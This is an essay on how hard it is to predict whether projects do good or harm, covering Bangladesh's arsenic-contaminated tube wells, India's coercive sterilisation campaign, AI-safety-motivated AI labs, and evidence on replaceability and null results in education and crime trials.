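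The following cases show how hard it can be in practice to predict whether a project will do good or harm. In each, serious, well-intentioned people expected to do a great deal of good.

### Tube wells in Bangladesh

In the 1970s many people in rural Bangladesh drank from ponds and other surface water full of faecal bacteria. About 140 of every 1,000 babies died, up to 36 of them from diarrhoea, according to Wu, van Geen and colleagues (2011), *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh*. UNICEF helped the government install tube wells, narrow pipes with a hand pump that draws up groundwater, and private suppliers soon began installing them too. From the 1970s to the 1990s Bangladesh gained an estimated 8.6 million shallow wells, and at least 94% of rural people switched from surface water to groundwater, according to Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019),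 *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water*.

Much of the groundwater contained natural arsenic. Smith, Lingas and Rahman explain in *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* that standard water tests did not include arsenic when the wells were installed, because nobody recognised it as a problem in water supplies. Arsenic also acts slowly, with skin lesions typically appearing after about 10 years and cancers after more than 20. A dermatologist in Calcutta identified the first cases in 1983, among patients from the Indian state of West Bengal, but the contamination of Bangladeshi wells was not confirmed until 1993. Smith and colleagues reported that 35 to 77 million of the country's 125 million people were at risk, and called the contamination the largest mass poisoning of a population in history.

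The best-known estimate of the deaths is in Flanagan, Johnston and Zheng (2012), *Arsenic in tube well water in Bangladesh*. They combined a 2009 survey of arsenic in household water with death rates at different levels of exposure from a study of about 116,000 people, and estimated that arsenic caused nearly 43,000 deaths a year, or about one in 18 adult deaths. About 24,000 of these were among people whose water exceeded the national limit of 50 micrograms per litre. The other 19,000, among people exposed to 10 to 50 micrograms, are much less certain, because some of these people had probably drunk worse water in the past and factors other than arsenic may have affected death rates at that level. Flanagan and colleagues call the death rates "fraught with uncertainties". The other available study would have given nearly twice as many deaths in this group, but they considered its death rate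 for the group implausible.

The arsenic deaths have to be weighed against the fall in infant deaths from diarrhoea. By the time Wu and colleagues wrote, diarrhoea was killing about 13 infants per 1,000, down from as many as 36. At roughly 3 million births a year, that is up to 69,000 fewer deaths annually. If the wells caused about 62% of the fall, they saved as many infants each year as the 43,000 adults that arsenic was killing. If an infant's death means 60 lost years of life and an adult's means 15, the wells had to cause only about 16% of the fall to save as many years of life as arsenic took.

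Nobody knows how much of the decline the wells caused. Wu and colleagues point out that analyses from the time don't support the common assumption that the wells were responsible. They think many changes together probably caused it, especially the spread of oral rehydration salts, a cheap treatment that replaces the water and salts a sick child loses. So whether one of the largest public health projects of the twentieth century did more good than harm depends partly on how much of the decline was due to these salts.

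The attempt to repair the damage provides evidence about the wells and may be a second case of harm. From 1999 the government and its donors tested about 5 million wells, painted the contaminated ones red and the safe ones green, and urged people to stop drinking from the red ones. Around a fifth of the population changed its source of water. Buchmann and colleagues used records of more than 12,000 children in the district of Barisal to compare households with and without contaminated wells in the same villages. Arsenic levels vary almost at random over short distances, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Child mortality in both followed nearly the same path before the campaign. Afterwards, the death rate of children under five was 46% higher in households with contaminated wells. The increase disappeared where families had enough deep wells nearby, which suggests that losing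 clean, convenient water caused it.

*Risky Trade-offs* (Mead, 2004) had already described a forecast by the epidemiologist Kamalini Lokuge and colleagues that moving people off the wells would reduce disease eventually but increase diarrhoea first. Wu and colleagues later found that even a green well might carry a higher risk of diarrhoea. In the Matlab area, children whose families used shallow wells with very little arsenic were 26% more likely to have diarrhoea than those whose families used shallow wells with a lot of it, probably because the clay and silt that often cover high-arsenic groundwater also keep out sewage.

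Buchmann and colleagues also doubted that the arsenic was killing many adults. Before 2000, adults in households with contaminated wells were no more likely to die than their neighbours. They argued that a well-known study in Araihazar district had exaggerated the danger because its uncontaminated wells happened to be in richer villages. If they are right, the wells were probably a great success and the campaign against them a harmful mistake. But they collected ages at death from only 53% of households, and newer evidence suggests they are wrong. NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025) describes a study that followed nearly 12,000 adults in Araihazar for two decades and repeatedly measured the arsenic in their urine. People whose levels went from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as people whose levels stayed high.

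Following changes in individuals is better than comparing villages once. It doesn't fully answer the objection, since people who found cleaner water may also have been better off in other ways, but those differences would have to be large to explain a halving of the death rate. Most likely, arsenic kills many adults and the loss of nearby wells killed many children. The wells may still have saved more people than they killed, though by a smaller margin than their promoters believed.

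Researchers in Taiwan linked arsenic in well water to skin cancer in 1968, but the people drilling wells in Bangladesh didn't use this information. Geologists from Britain's Natural Environment Research Council reported on the country's groundwater without testing for arsenic, and a Bangladeshi villager sued the council. In *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, threw out the claim. One difficulty was showing that the geologists were negligent in not questioning the "current orthodoxy" that such tests were unnecessary.

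Most of the harm could also have been avoided without giving up the benefit. Deep groundwater usually contains much less arsenic, although a deep well costs about $800, compared with $200 for a shallow one. Testing a well costs far less than drilling either. Once millions of families owned their own pumps, the mistake was much harder to undo. In 2019, two decades after the testing campaign began, 17.5 million people still drank water with arsenic above the national limit, according to the Bangladesh Bureau of Statistics' *Water Quality Thematic Report* (2021).

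### Population control and India's Emergency

The arsenic was a geological accident, but the harm from population control came from people deliberately using force to do what donors had encouraged them to do with consent.

From the 1950s, wealthy Americans and their foundations paid for a worldwide effort to slow population growth because they expected that growth to cause famine and war. John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded the Population Council in 1952 to support research on contraception and population, and the Ford Foundation became one of its main backers. Ford also paid for advisers, training and research in India, which had started a national family planning programme in 1952. Over the next two decades, India's programme came to rely on numerical targets and cash payments for people who agreed to sterilisation.

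In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no public office, made sterilisation a personal cause. Officials had quotas to meet, and some withheld wages, licences or government housing from people who refused. In places police rounded men up. The Shah Commission, the official inquiry that followed, counted about 2.6 million sterilisations in the financial year 1975–76 and 8.1 million in 1976–77, nearly twice that year's target. It recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations, and more than 500 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. In November 1976, at the height of the campaign, the World Bank's president, Robert McNamara, visited India and praised the government's determination.

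The historian Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), places a good deal of responsibility for the coercion on the international movement that the foundations helped to create, because it treated births as a problem for experts to manage and judged programmes by how many people they sterilised or fitted with contraceptive devices. In the foundations' defence, an elected Indian government had chosen family planning before most of the foreign money arrived, and coercion on this scale required the Emergency, which no foundation caused. Rockefeller had also changed course by then. At a United Nations conference in Bucharest in 1974, he called for a thorough rethinking of population work, with more attention to development and the position of women.

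Even if foundation support accounted for only 5% of the sterilisations, that would be more than 500,000 operations, many of them forced, and about 90 deaths. The 5% is a guess, and the dispute about cause is largely about what the true share is.

The same movement did a lot of good. It paid for contraceptives that hundreds of millions of women have chosen to use, including the copper intrauterine device, which the Population Council developed. India's fertility rate has fallen from nearly six children per woman in the 1950s to about two. The Emergency probably contributed little to that decline and may have delayed it. Voters threw the government out in March 1977, and annual sterilisations fell to under a million. The programme has relied mostly on sterilising women ever since, because politicians came to see vasectomy as too dangerous a subject.

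This case is awkward for the list of hits that Karnofsky used to defend hits-based giving. The list includes the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's support for the contraceptive pill. The foundations that paid for the Green Revolution also paid for population control in the same decades, often in the same countries. They funded both because they feared that there would be more people than food. A donor in the 1960s who followed the rules of hits-based giving, backing an important and neglected cause without waiting for consensus, could easily have chosen any of the three. The sterilisation campaign differed from the other two in using coercion. Karnofsky's safeguards would have ruled that out in any project he ran himself, but they are less help to a donor whose partner turns to coercion fifteen years later.

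### AI safety and the founding of AI labs

The third case is still going on, and people who have studied it closely disagree about whether its overall effect is good or bad. Several of the leading AI companies grew partly out of the worry that AI might destroy humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about that danger since the early 2000s, introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of their first backers. Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI safely and for everyone's benefit. In 2021 a group of its staff left to start Anthropic, which they meant to be even more careful. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

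In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI already had pledges of up to $1 billion, so Open Philanthropy justified the grant mainly as a way to gain a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance. Much of the pledged money never arrived. OpenAI has put total donations to its non-profit at about $130 million, which makes this grant nearly a quarter of them. The grant was still much smaller than the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019.

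The argument that these efforts did harm is that they sped up the development they were supposed to make safe and added competitors to a race. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky may have "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", crediting him with a part in both DeepMind's funding and the decision to start OpenAI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work.) Altman meant this largely as praise, but Yudkowsky wants the research stopped. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that any group that builds superhuman AI with current methods will cause human extinction, however good its intentions. If they are right, having a careful company at the front of the race does almost no good, so there is almost no benefit to offset whatever speedup its founding caused.

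Anthropic takes the other side, calling its position a "calculated bet" in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, many of the same researchers would presumably have worked at Google or Meta, with fewer colleagues who took the danger seriously. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without help from AI safety donors. Safety researchers at the new companies also helped to develop techniques for training models on people's judgements of their answers. It is unclear whether even that did more good than harm, because the techniques made models better behaved but also made ChatGPT good enough to start a commercial rush.

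Open Philanthropy hoped for influence over OpenAI's governance. This is the easiest part of the bet to check, and it has gone badly. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within a week, and Toner lost her seat. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the paper on the other heavy tail, went to work at OpenAI and resigned in 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. In *AI 2027* (2025), he and several colleagues described a race between AI developers. In one of its two endings, nearly everyone dies.

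It is still very unclear whether the whole effort did more good than harm, even to someone who is quite sure that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic changed the world a great deal. The attempt to influence OpenAI may have failed, but founding Anthropic may have done enough good to outweigh the harm from that failure. Or the two efforts may have sped up the race without making either company safe enough. Even very small effects matter a lot here. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, raising or lowering its probability by one percentage point means 80 million more or fewer deaths on average.

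OpenAI's plan drew warnings at the start, as did moving people off the wells in Bangladesh. Days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that sharing powerful AI with everyone would help the most careless developers as much as the most careful. OpenAI later stopped publishing its most capable models, partly for similar reasons. Its critics had correctly predicted one way the project could go wrong, but OpenAI ended up following a different plan from the one they criticised.

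## The case that success overstates impact

A project can succeed enormously and still have little impact if the world would have got much the same thing without it. This was Ngo's main reply to Pace's claim about heavy tails. Ngo agreed that success has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution, but thought that impact often follows a very different distribution. If Facebook hadn't become the leading social network, MySpace would have. Yahoo was an alternative to Google, and Leibniz to Newton. The alternatives would probably have been only slightly worse. Network effects and global markets turn a small advantage in quality into a huge advantage in earnings, so the size of a fortune is a poor measure of what its owner added.

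Ngo also argued that Western societies had changed little in fifty years, and that information technology had hardly raised labour productivity. A commenter pointed out that many economists credit the technology with much of America's productivity growth from the 1990s to the mid-2000s. Ngo retracted the productivity claim, but the argument about rivals doesn't depend on it.

### Subtracting the rival

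Suppose that a successful product is worth 1,000 units to the world, and that a rival would otherwise have produced one worth 950. The winner's impact is 1,000 − 950 = 50. A project worth only 100 that nobody else would have attempted has twice the impact. Often the rival is only a possibility, and then

expected impact = V − r × W

where V is the value of the success, r is the probability that a rival would have replaced it, and W is the value of the rival's version. If r is 80% in this example, the expected impact is 240, and if r is 50% it is 525. Whether a rival would have turned up at all can therefore matter much more than how good the rival's version would have been.

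Subtracting what rivals would have supplied makes gains smaller, but not necessarily more equal. If rivals would have supplied 95% of the value of every project, a hit worth 1,000 shrinks to 50 and an ordinary success worth 10 shrinks to 0.5, so the hit is still worth 100 times as much. Ngo's conclusion holds only if the largest successes are the most replaceable. If rivals would have supplied 95% of the hit but only 20% of the ordinary success, the impacts are 50 and 8, and the hit is worth only about six times as much. Costs also matter more after the subtraction. If the hit with an impact of 50 required spending 60, and the rival would have spent the same amount either way, the net payoff is −10.

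Replacement also shrinks harms, so it shortens both tails, though perhaps not equally. Many companies will pursue a profitable product whether or not it is harmful, but an overconfident group may make a blunder that nobody else would have made.

### How often someone else gets there

Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone in 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray filed a competing claim. Famous examples like this can't show how common such coincidences are. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews studies that tried to measure how often they happen.

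Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966 and found that 1.2% had already been beaten to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, this happens in about 2.5% of projects. Hill and Stein found a similar rate in structural biology, where researchers deposit their models of proteins in a shared data bank before publication, usually in confidence. They used these records to identify teams working independently on the same protein, which happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. The rate is much lower for patents. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the American patent office used to rule on who had invented it first. It made 1,329 of these decisions from 1998 to 2014, equivalent to about 0.02% of successful applications.

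Clancy used the academic figures to estimate how often someone else would eventually publish an abandoned idea. If the chance is 2–3% each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years, which would make most papers hard to replace.

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) examined about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a plausible mechanism or seriously tried to build the invention, apparently independently. For 72, or 38% of the full set, more than one person succeeded or came close. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

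Potter's rate is higher partly because the count includes efforts made many years apart. Important problems also attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that several teams had worked out received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. If an important discovery has a 10% chance each year of a second discoverer, the chance that nobody else makes it within 20 years falls to 12%. This is the pattern Ngo's argument depends on, at least when people can see in advance that a discovery will be important.

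All these counts may miss people who could have made the same discovery, because people usually drop a problem once somebody else has solved it. John Hedley Brooke explains in the *London Review of Books* that the sociologist Robert Merton thought most discoveries with a single discoverer were cases where the first success had forestalled other people's.

Wars offer a partial test, since they keep scientists from hearing about each other's results. After the First World War broke out, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted apart. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed areas in which Americans had done little. Even a capable scientific community can miss something for decades. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years before a Soviet mathematician opened up a body of work on such questions. Yet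 the arrival of Soviet mathematics had no clear effect on the total number of papers or their citations. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have already crossed the border, or that both sides may have found them.

### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. The dead scientists' collaborators then published far fewer articles in those subfields, but other scientists published 8.6% more on average. The additional articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many came from people who had not worked in the field before.

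This is good evidence that a field can do without its star, but weaker evidence that others do the work the star would have done, because the newcomers drew on different earlier research and took the field in new directions. The scientists were also already eminent when they died, so their deaths show only how replaceable they were from then on. Their fields might have advanced much less without the discoveries that had made these scientists famous.

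### Delays, lock-in and neglected problems

A success can still have a large impact when someone else was certain to achieve the same thing years later. Suppose a vaccine saves 100,000 lives a year, and a rival would have produced an equally good one five years later. The first team saved 500,000 lives. Having an idea early isn't enough to have this kind of impact. Julius Lilienfeld patented a transistor design in 1926, but almost certainly no one could have built a working one with the materials then available. Bell Labs filed its own transistor patent in 1948.

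Who wins can also matter because winners are hard to remove. The network effects that let a slightly better company take the market also protect it from competitors afterwards, so its decisions may affect users for decades. Ngo thought this power was smaller than it looks, because Facebook's executives need to keep their users' trust and avoid antitrust cases, and Wikipedia's founders depend on editors who are committed to impartiality. In science, however, Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and resource barriers kept outsiders away, and concluded that star scientists hold on to their positions "a bit too long". If a leader can keep other ideas out, two equally talented candidates may have very different effects in that position.

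Few people could replace someone working on a neglected problem. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter's list shows a high rate of multiple invention even though it includes some inventions of this kind, but Potter considers this weak evidence because the count doesn't separate them from inventions that everyone wanted.

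Neglect may also be temporary. In *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness* (2014), Brian Tomasik guessed that research on controlling advanced AI received about $1 million a year. Extra money looked extremely valuable, but Tomasik expected the field to grow even without the early donors, which would make their contribution a tiny part of the total. By late 2017, Tomasik thought this growth had largely happened. But the early donors may have helped cause it, as Tomasik recognised. If so, their money was much harder to replace than the later millions.

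### Unusual goals and ordinary methods

Ngo admitted that existential risk was an awkward exception. Ngo expected entrepreneurs to have already tried most routes to large-scale influence, yet a small group seemed to be having a large influence in this area. Ngo tentatively explained this using the economist Tyler Cowen's remarks about famous investors. Ray Dalio made billions from one basic point about real interest rates, and Peter Lynch bought shares in products he liked when consumer companies were taking off. A person who finds one winning idea can achieve a great deal without being exceptional at anything else. Similarly, a fan of science fiction may be quick to see that existential risk matters but no better than other people at founding companies.

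Ngo's distinction between high-impact goals and high-variance strategies matters in large part because other people might achieve the same goal anyway. Suppose two goals are each worth 100, and other people have a 90% chance of achieving the crowded goal and a 10% chance of achieving the neglected one. A new project has an independent 30% chance of success with standard methods, or 10% with unusual ones.

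| Expected impact | Standard methods | Strange methods |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded goal | 3 | 1 |
| Neglected goal | 27 | 9 |

Choosing the neglected goal multiplies the impact by nine, and choosing the strange methods divides it by three. The division by three is an assumption, and Pace could reply that a new problem may have no standard method that works. But for policy, Ngo had a proven method in mind, which was to have ideas ready for a crisis. The plan came from the economist Milton Friedman, and Ngo cited the influence of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, on Margaret Thatcher's government. Still, Ngo and Pace agreed that policy work is much more valuable for people who think very strategically and look beyond the usual options, which narrows their disagreement.

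A project that uses standard methods can still have an unusual payoff. The project with the neglected goal and standard methods fails 70% of the time, and its successes can be very large.

### Do charities differ as much as they seem to?

Tomasik doubted the claim, sometimes made by effective altruists, that some charities are thousands of times more cost-effective than others. He thought that many probably differ by a factor of 10 to 100, that those within one field probably differ by less than about 5, and that some do net harm. These figures refer to expected value, as someone might estimate it after years of study. If charities bought lottery tickets, the winners would do a million times better than the losers, but nobody could have picked them in advance. Tomasik's argument is therefore compatible with a very long right tail of actual results. It more directly challenges donors who think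 they can tell beforehand which charities will be in that tail.

A charity's success at its main goal can overstate its advantage over other charities, because charities also have other effects, such as training staff, producing research and influencing donors. In Tomasik's example, charity A scores 1,000 on its main effect and charity B scores 1. On three other effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, and B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is 147 times as good as B rather than 1,000 times. People also move between causes. If 5% of the people a useless cause attracts later move to a valuable one, recruiting for the useless cause is worth about 5% as much as recruiting for the valuable one. And an excellent charity can usually find other donors, so any one donation to it is easier to replace.

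A blogger named Ben replied in *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) that the qualities of a charity multiply, like Cotton-Barratt's three factors. If total impact is the direct effect times an independent factor for side effects, a thousandfold difference in expected direct effect carries over in full to expected total impact. Tomasik answered in the comments that although one charity can be twice as well run as another, none can double the amount of peace in the world. If the total good is peace times philosophical progress, and both stand at 100, raising each by 1 adds 201 units, only 1 of which comes from multiplying the two increases together.

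In Ben's best counterexample, handing out twice as many bed nets should also produce twice as many extra years of schooling. Tomasik's examples, such as training and publicity, don't grow in proportion to the main effect. How much the gap narrows depends on the size of these separate effects. In the worked example, they make up six of charity B's seven units. If they came to 0.1 instead, A would be about 936 times as good as B, and Tomasik's correction would hardly matter.

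Ratios are also a poor guide when charities can do harm. A commenter noted that scores of −5 and +400 differ in magnitude by a factor of less than 100, even though a charity with the first score makes the world worse and one with the second makes it much better.

### Dividing the credit

Sarah Weiler (2024), in *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, questioned whether impact can be attributed to individuals at all. (A power law is one kind of heavy-tailed distribution.) The inventors of the polio vaccine depended on the people who had taught and supported them, and on the governments, health workers and willing patients who put the vaccine to use. An American president depends on Congress, other countries and public opinion. Weiler argued that if credit were shared among everyone who contributed, no individual's share would be orders of magnitude larger than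 everyone else's.

Jeff Kaufman replied with an example of two people with unimportant jobs who give to the same effective charities, one $100,000 a year and the other $1,000. Weiler agreed that the first has 100 times the impact, other things being equal. Within two weeks, Weiler had tentatively accepted that impact follows a power law in some kinds of decisions, but still held that supporting contributions flatten the distribution.

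Another commenter on Weiler's essay pointed out that although a president shares power with Congress, the average member matters far less than the president because there are more than 500 of them, and that the president's staff are easier to replace than the president. The commenter also cited research on the unexpected deaths of chief executives as evidence that the best chief executives are much better than the average. That seems to conflict with what happened after the deaths of star scientists, but a company's results and the number of articles in a field are very different measures.

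Part of the dispute comes from treating credit and impact as the same quantity. Suppose a result worth 90 requires all three members of a group. Each has an impact of 90, because without that person there is no result. Their impacts add up to 270, three times what the group achieved. The Shapley value, which some of Weiler's commenters recommended, avoids this by averaging what each person adds over every order in which the group could have assembled. Here it gives each person 30. For someone deciding whether to stay, the relevant number is still 90, but anyone adding up the achievements of several funders or organisations needs to divide the credit to avoid counting the same success several times.

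Replacement produces the opposite error. If either of two people could achieve the result alone and would step in for the other, neither has any impact, although the result is still worth 90. The Shapley value gives each of them 45. One can safely leave, but if both leave because they think they are replaceable, the whole 90 is lost.

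## How many projects change nothing

Randomised controlled trials avoid much of the argument about replacement. Researchers assign people by lottery to either a programme or the usual services, then estimate the programme's effect from the difference between the two groups. This comparison accounts for the services people would have had anyway, though it can't show whether another organisation would have run the same programme. Trials can therefore test the first part of Pace's picture, that most projects change nothing. A fair count requires a collection of trials that weren't chosen for their success.

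### Education grants

The Investing in Innovation Fund, or i3, is an unusually good collection of this kind. Between 2010 and 2016 the US Department of Education awarded 172 grants, worth $1.4 billion in total, to universities, school districts and non-profits that wanted to try out ways of helping pupils learn. Every grantee had to pay for an independent evaluation, and all but one of the evaluators registered their plans in advance, which makes a bad result hard to bury. Goodson, McCormick and colleagues (2024), in *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund*, reviewed the 148 evaluations that were complete by August 2021. In 39 of them, pupils did significantly better on at least one outcome and significantly worse on none. (A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.)

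The usual figure for i3's success rate is 26%, or 39 of 148 evaluations. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, put the failure rate at 74%. But 36 of the 148 evaluations were not rigorous enough to show whether anything had worked, so dividing by 148 counts programmes with weak evaluations as failures. Among the other 112, which met the department's standards, the success rate is 35%. (Goodson and colleagues divide by 111, because the review of one evaluation covered only teachers, and also get 35%.) The most common result among the 112 was no significant effect, and only a few grants left pupils worse off.

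New ideas had the lowest success rate, at 15%, or a little over 20% if only the rigorous evaluations count. Even strategies with good evidence that they had worked elsewhere showed a benefit again in only 24 of 49 cases, or about half.

An earlier tally, *The Investing in Innovation Fund* by Boulay, Goodson and Olsen, covered the first 67 i3 evaluations and found a benefit in 12 of the 49 that met the standards, or 24%. Later evaluations raised the rate, perhaps partly because the department had pushed for larger samples.

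The Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American group that promoted the use of trials, found a much lower figure in *Randomized Controlled Trials Commissioned by the Institute of Education Sciences Since 2002* (2013). The institute is the research arm of the same department. Of the 90 programmes and teaching methods tested, 11 (12%) had positive effects. Of the 77 whose trials had no major flaws, 7 (9%) did.

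Part of the gap between 9% and 35% comes from the counting rules. An i3 grant counted as a success if just one of several outcomes was good. The Coalition judged each programme by its most important outcome, usually pupils' achievement, at the latest measurement. It also put two significant gains in the "weak or no positive effects" group because they were only 0.05 and 0.06 standard deviations of pupils' scores. Any harmful programmes must be in that group too, so not all of its 79 programmes had null results.

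Two more recent evaluations of single programmes show how much the verdict depends on such rules. *Evaluation of the Networks for School Improvement (NSI) Initiative* (Musaddiq, Seifert and Schlosser, 2026) found that a scheme funded by the Gates Foundation raised maths scores in its work with eighth-graders by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 37th to the 40th percentile, but didn't improve English scores, attendance or suspension rates. On those four outcomes, the scheme is a success by the i3 rule and a disappointment by most others. UChicago Education Lab's *PLI Interim Report* (2025) found that tutoring raised scores by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, which the lab equates to one or two months of extra learning. The Coalition would presumably have called a gain of 0.06 weak, though many parents might disagree.

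*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) is the largest of these education collections, with 141 trials and more than 1.2 million pupils. A British funder and an American funder commissioned the trials, and both publish every result. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, and 23% of the trials showed a significant benefit.

### Government programmes and crime

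Whole government programmes have a similar record. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website about evaluation, lists 13 large trials that the US government has commissioned to test entire programmes set up by Congress. In 11, the programme had either no significant effect on its main targets or a small effect that soon faded. Early Head Start, for poor families with infants and toddlers, improved some language and social skills at age five, but no significant gains remained by age ten. The clear success was National Guard Youth ChalleNGe, a residential programme for teenagers who had dropped out of school. Three years later, its participants were earning 20% more than the control group. A job training programme for adults raised earnings by 5 to 10%, though the gain was significant only in some years.

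A national programme with an average effect of zero may still include many projects that help or harm. Head Start, the preschool programme, pays for local centres with different teachers, curricula and hours. According to Straight Talk on Evidence, some of these centres probably help children, while ineffective or even harmful ones bring down the average.

In 1987 the sociologist Peter Rossi described this pattern as the "Iron Law of Evaluation", which Straight Talk on Evidence reprints. According to the law, evaluations of large social programmes will on average find no net effect. Rossi added a "Stainless Steel Law", under which better-designed evaluations are more likely to find zero effect. He meant the iron law mainly for large programmes run by established government agencies, and excluded small demonstrations and programmes run by their designers. He later acknowledged that some rigorous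 evaluations had found important benefits. Taken literally, the iron law is wrong about the 141 education trials, because their average effect is small but clearly above zero (the 95% confidence interval is 0.04 to 0.08). It is a much better guide to what a typical evaluator will report.

Stevenson, an economist who teaches law, made a similar argument about criminal justice in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*. She used a 2006 survey in which two criminologists collected fifty years of randomised trials. They included every English-language trial they found with at least 100 participants and a measure of offending. The 122 trials covered therapy, job training, boot camps, drug courts, extra policing of high-crime places, and much else. The programme had a significant effect in the desired direction in 29 trials (24%). The estimate was in the desired direction in 77 trials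 (63%), whether or not it was significant.

| Collection | Number tested | Significant benefit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| i3 grants with rigorous evaluations | 112 | 39 | 35% |
| Institute of Education Sciences, to 2013 | 90 | 11 | 12% |
| Large British and American education trials | 141 | about 32 | 23% |
| Whole US federal programmes | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Criminal justice trials | 122 | 29 | 24% |

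Some of the American education trials appear in more than one row, so the five samples are not independent. Still, in every row at least 65% of the programmes showed no clear benefit.

### No effect, or no answer

Many of those programmes may have worked a little. A trial produces an estimate and a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true effect in 95% of trials. If the interval includes zero, the result is statistically null. The interval shows that a programme has little or no effect only if it also excludes any effect worth having, as an interval from −0.02 to 0.02 would.

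The confidence intervals in the 141 education trials were 0.30 standard deviations wide on average. An interval of that width around an estimate of 0.06 runs from −0.09 to 0.21. That range extends from a modest loss to a gain nearly as large as the improvement in American pupils' reading scores between fifth and sixth grade, which is about 0.23. A school that reads "no significant effect" in the summary of such a trial therefore learns very little about whether to adopt the programme.

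With an interval that wide, an estimate has to exceed 0.15 to be significant. If 100 programmes each raised scores by exactly 0.06, and researchers tested each one in a trial of this precision, about 12 trials would show a significant benefit and 88 wouldn't, even though every programme worked. To detect an effect of 0.06 four times out of five, the interval would have to shrink to a width of about 0.08. That would take roughly 13 times as many pupils, and the median trial already had more than 2,000.

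Some of the real trials were more precise than this. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated that the trials had, on average, a 23% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06, and 23% of them did find a significant benefit. That is the share we would expect if every programme had the same small effect. The effects can't all have been quite the same, because the estimates varied more than chance would explain, but the share is still very weak evidence that three quarters of the programmes did nothing.

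A Bayes factor can separate trials that found evidence of no effect from trials that were inconclusive. It measures how many times more likely the data are if the programme has an effect than if it has none. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis treated values between 1/3 and 3 as uninformative, which left 40% of the trials uninformative, 38% supporting no effect, and 23% supporting an effect. The 38% may still include some programmes with tiny gains, because the test compared no effect with effects that averaged about 0.16, and a true effect of 0.02 is much closer to zero than to 0.16.

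Stevenson acknowledged that some of the criminal justice trials were probably too small, but argued that so many null results together still mean that effects are generally small or absent. If every programme had a worthwhile effect, then even with only a 40% chance of detecting it in each trial, about 49 of the 122 trials should have had significant results, but only 29 did. So the programmes can't all have a worthwhile effect, though many of them still could.

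How many programmes could have changed nothing depends on the strength of the trials. If each programme either helps, does nothing, or does harm, the harms are as large as the benefits, and no trials are missing, then Stevenson's two counts (29 significant benefits and 77 estimates in the right direction) are enough to work out how many programmes are of each type.

| Chance that a trial detects a real effect | Help | Do nothing | Do harm |
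|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27% | 71% | 1% |
| 40% | 59% | 11% | 30% |

The same results fit a world where most programmes have no effect and one where nearly all have some effect. In the second, about 15 of the 122 trials should have shown significant harm, compared with about three in the first. Estimating how many projects change nothing therefore requires counting the harmful ones too.

### The nulls that nobody publishes

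The success rate in published research is usually higher than in these collections, because journals prefer positive results and researchers often don't write up other results. Suppose 24 of 100 trials find a benefit. If journals publish all 24 but only a third of the rest, readers will see a success rate of about 49%. Stevenson cites an estimate by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. At that ratio, the apparent success rate would be about 90%. In a survey of quantitative criminologists that Stevenson also cites, 43% admitted that they had left null results unreported.

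Publication bias also exaggerates the size of effects. In the example of 100 programmes that each raise scores by 0.06, the 12 or so significant trials are those where chance pushed the estimate above 0.15, and their estimates average about 0.19. Someone who reads only those trials will get the false impression of a long right tail, in which few programmes work but those few work three times as well as they really do.

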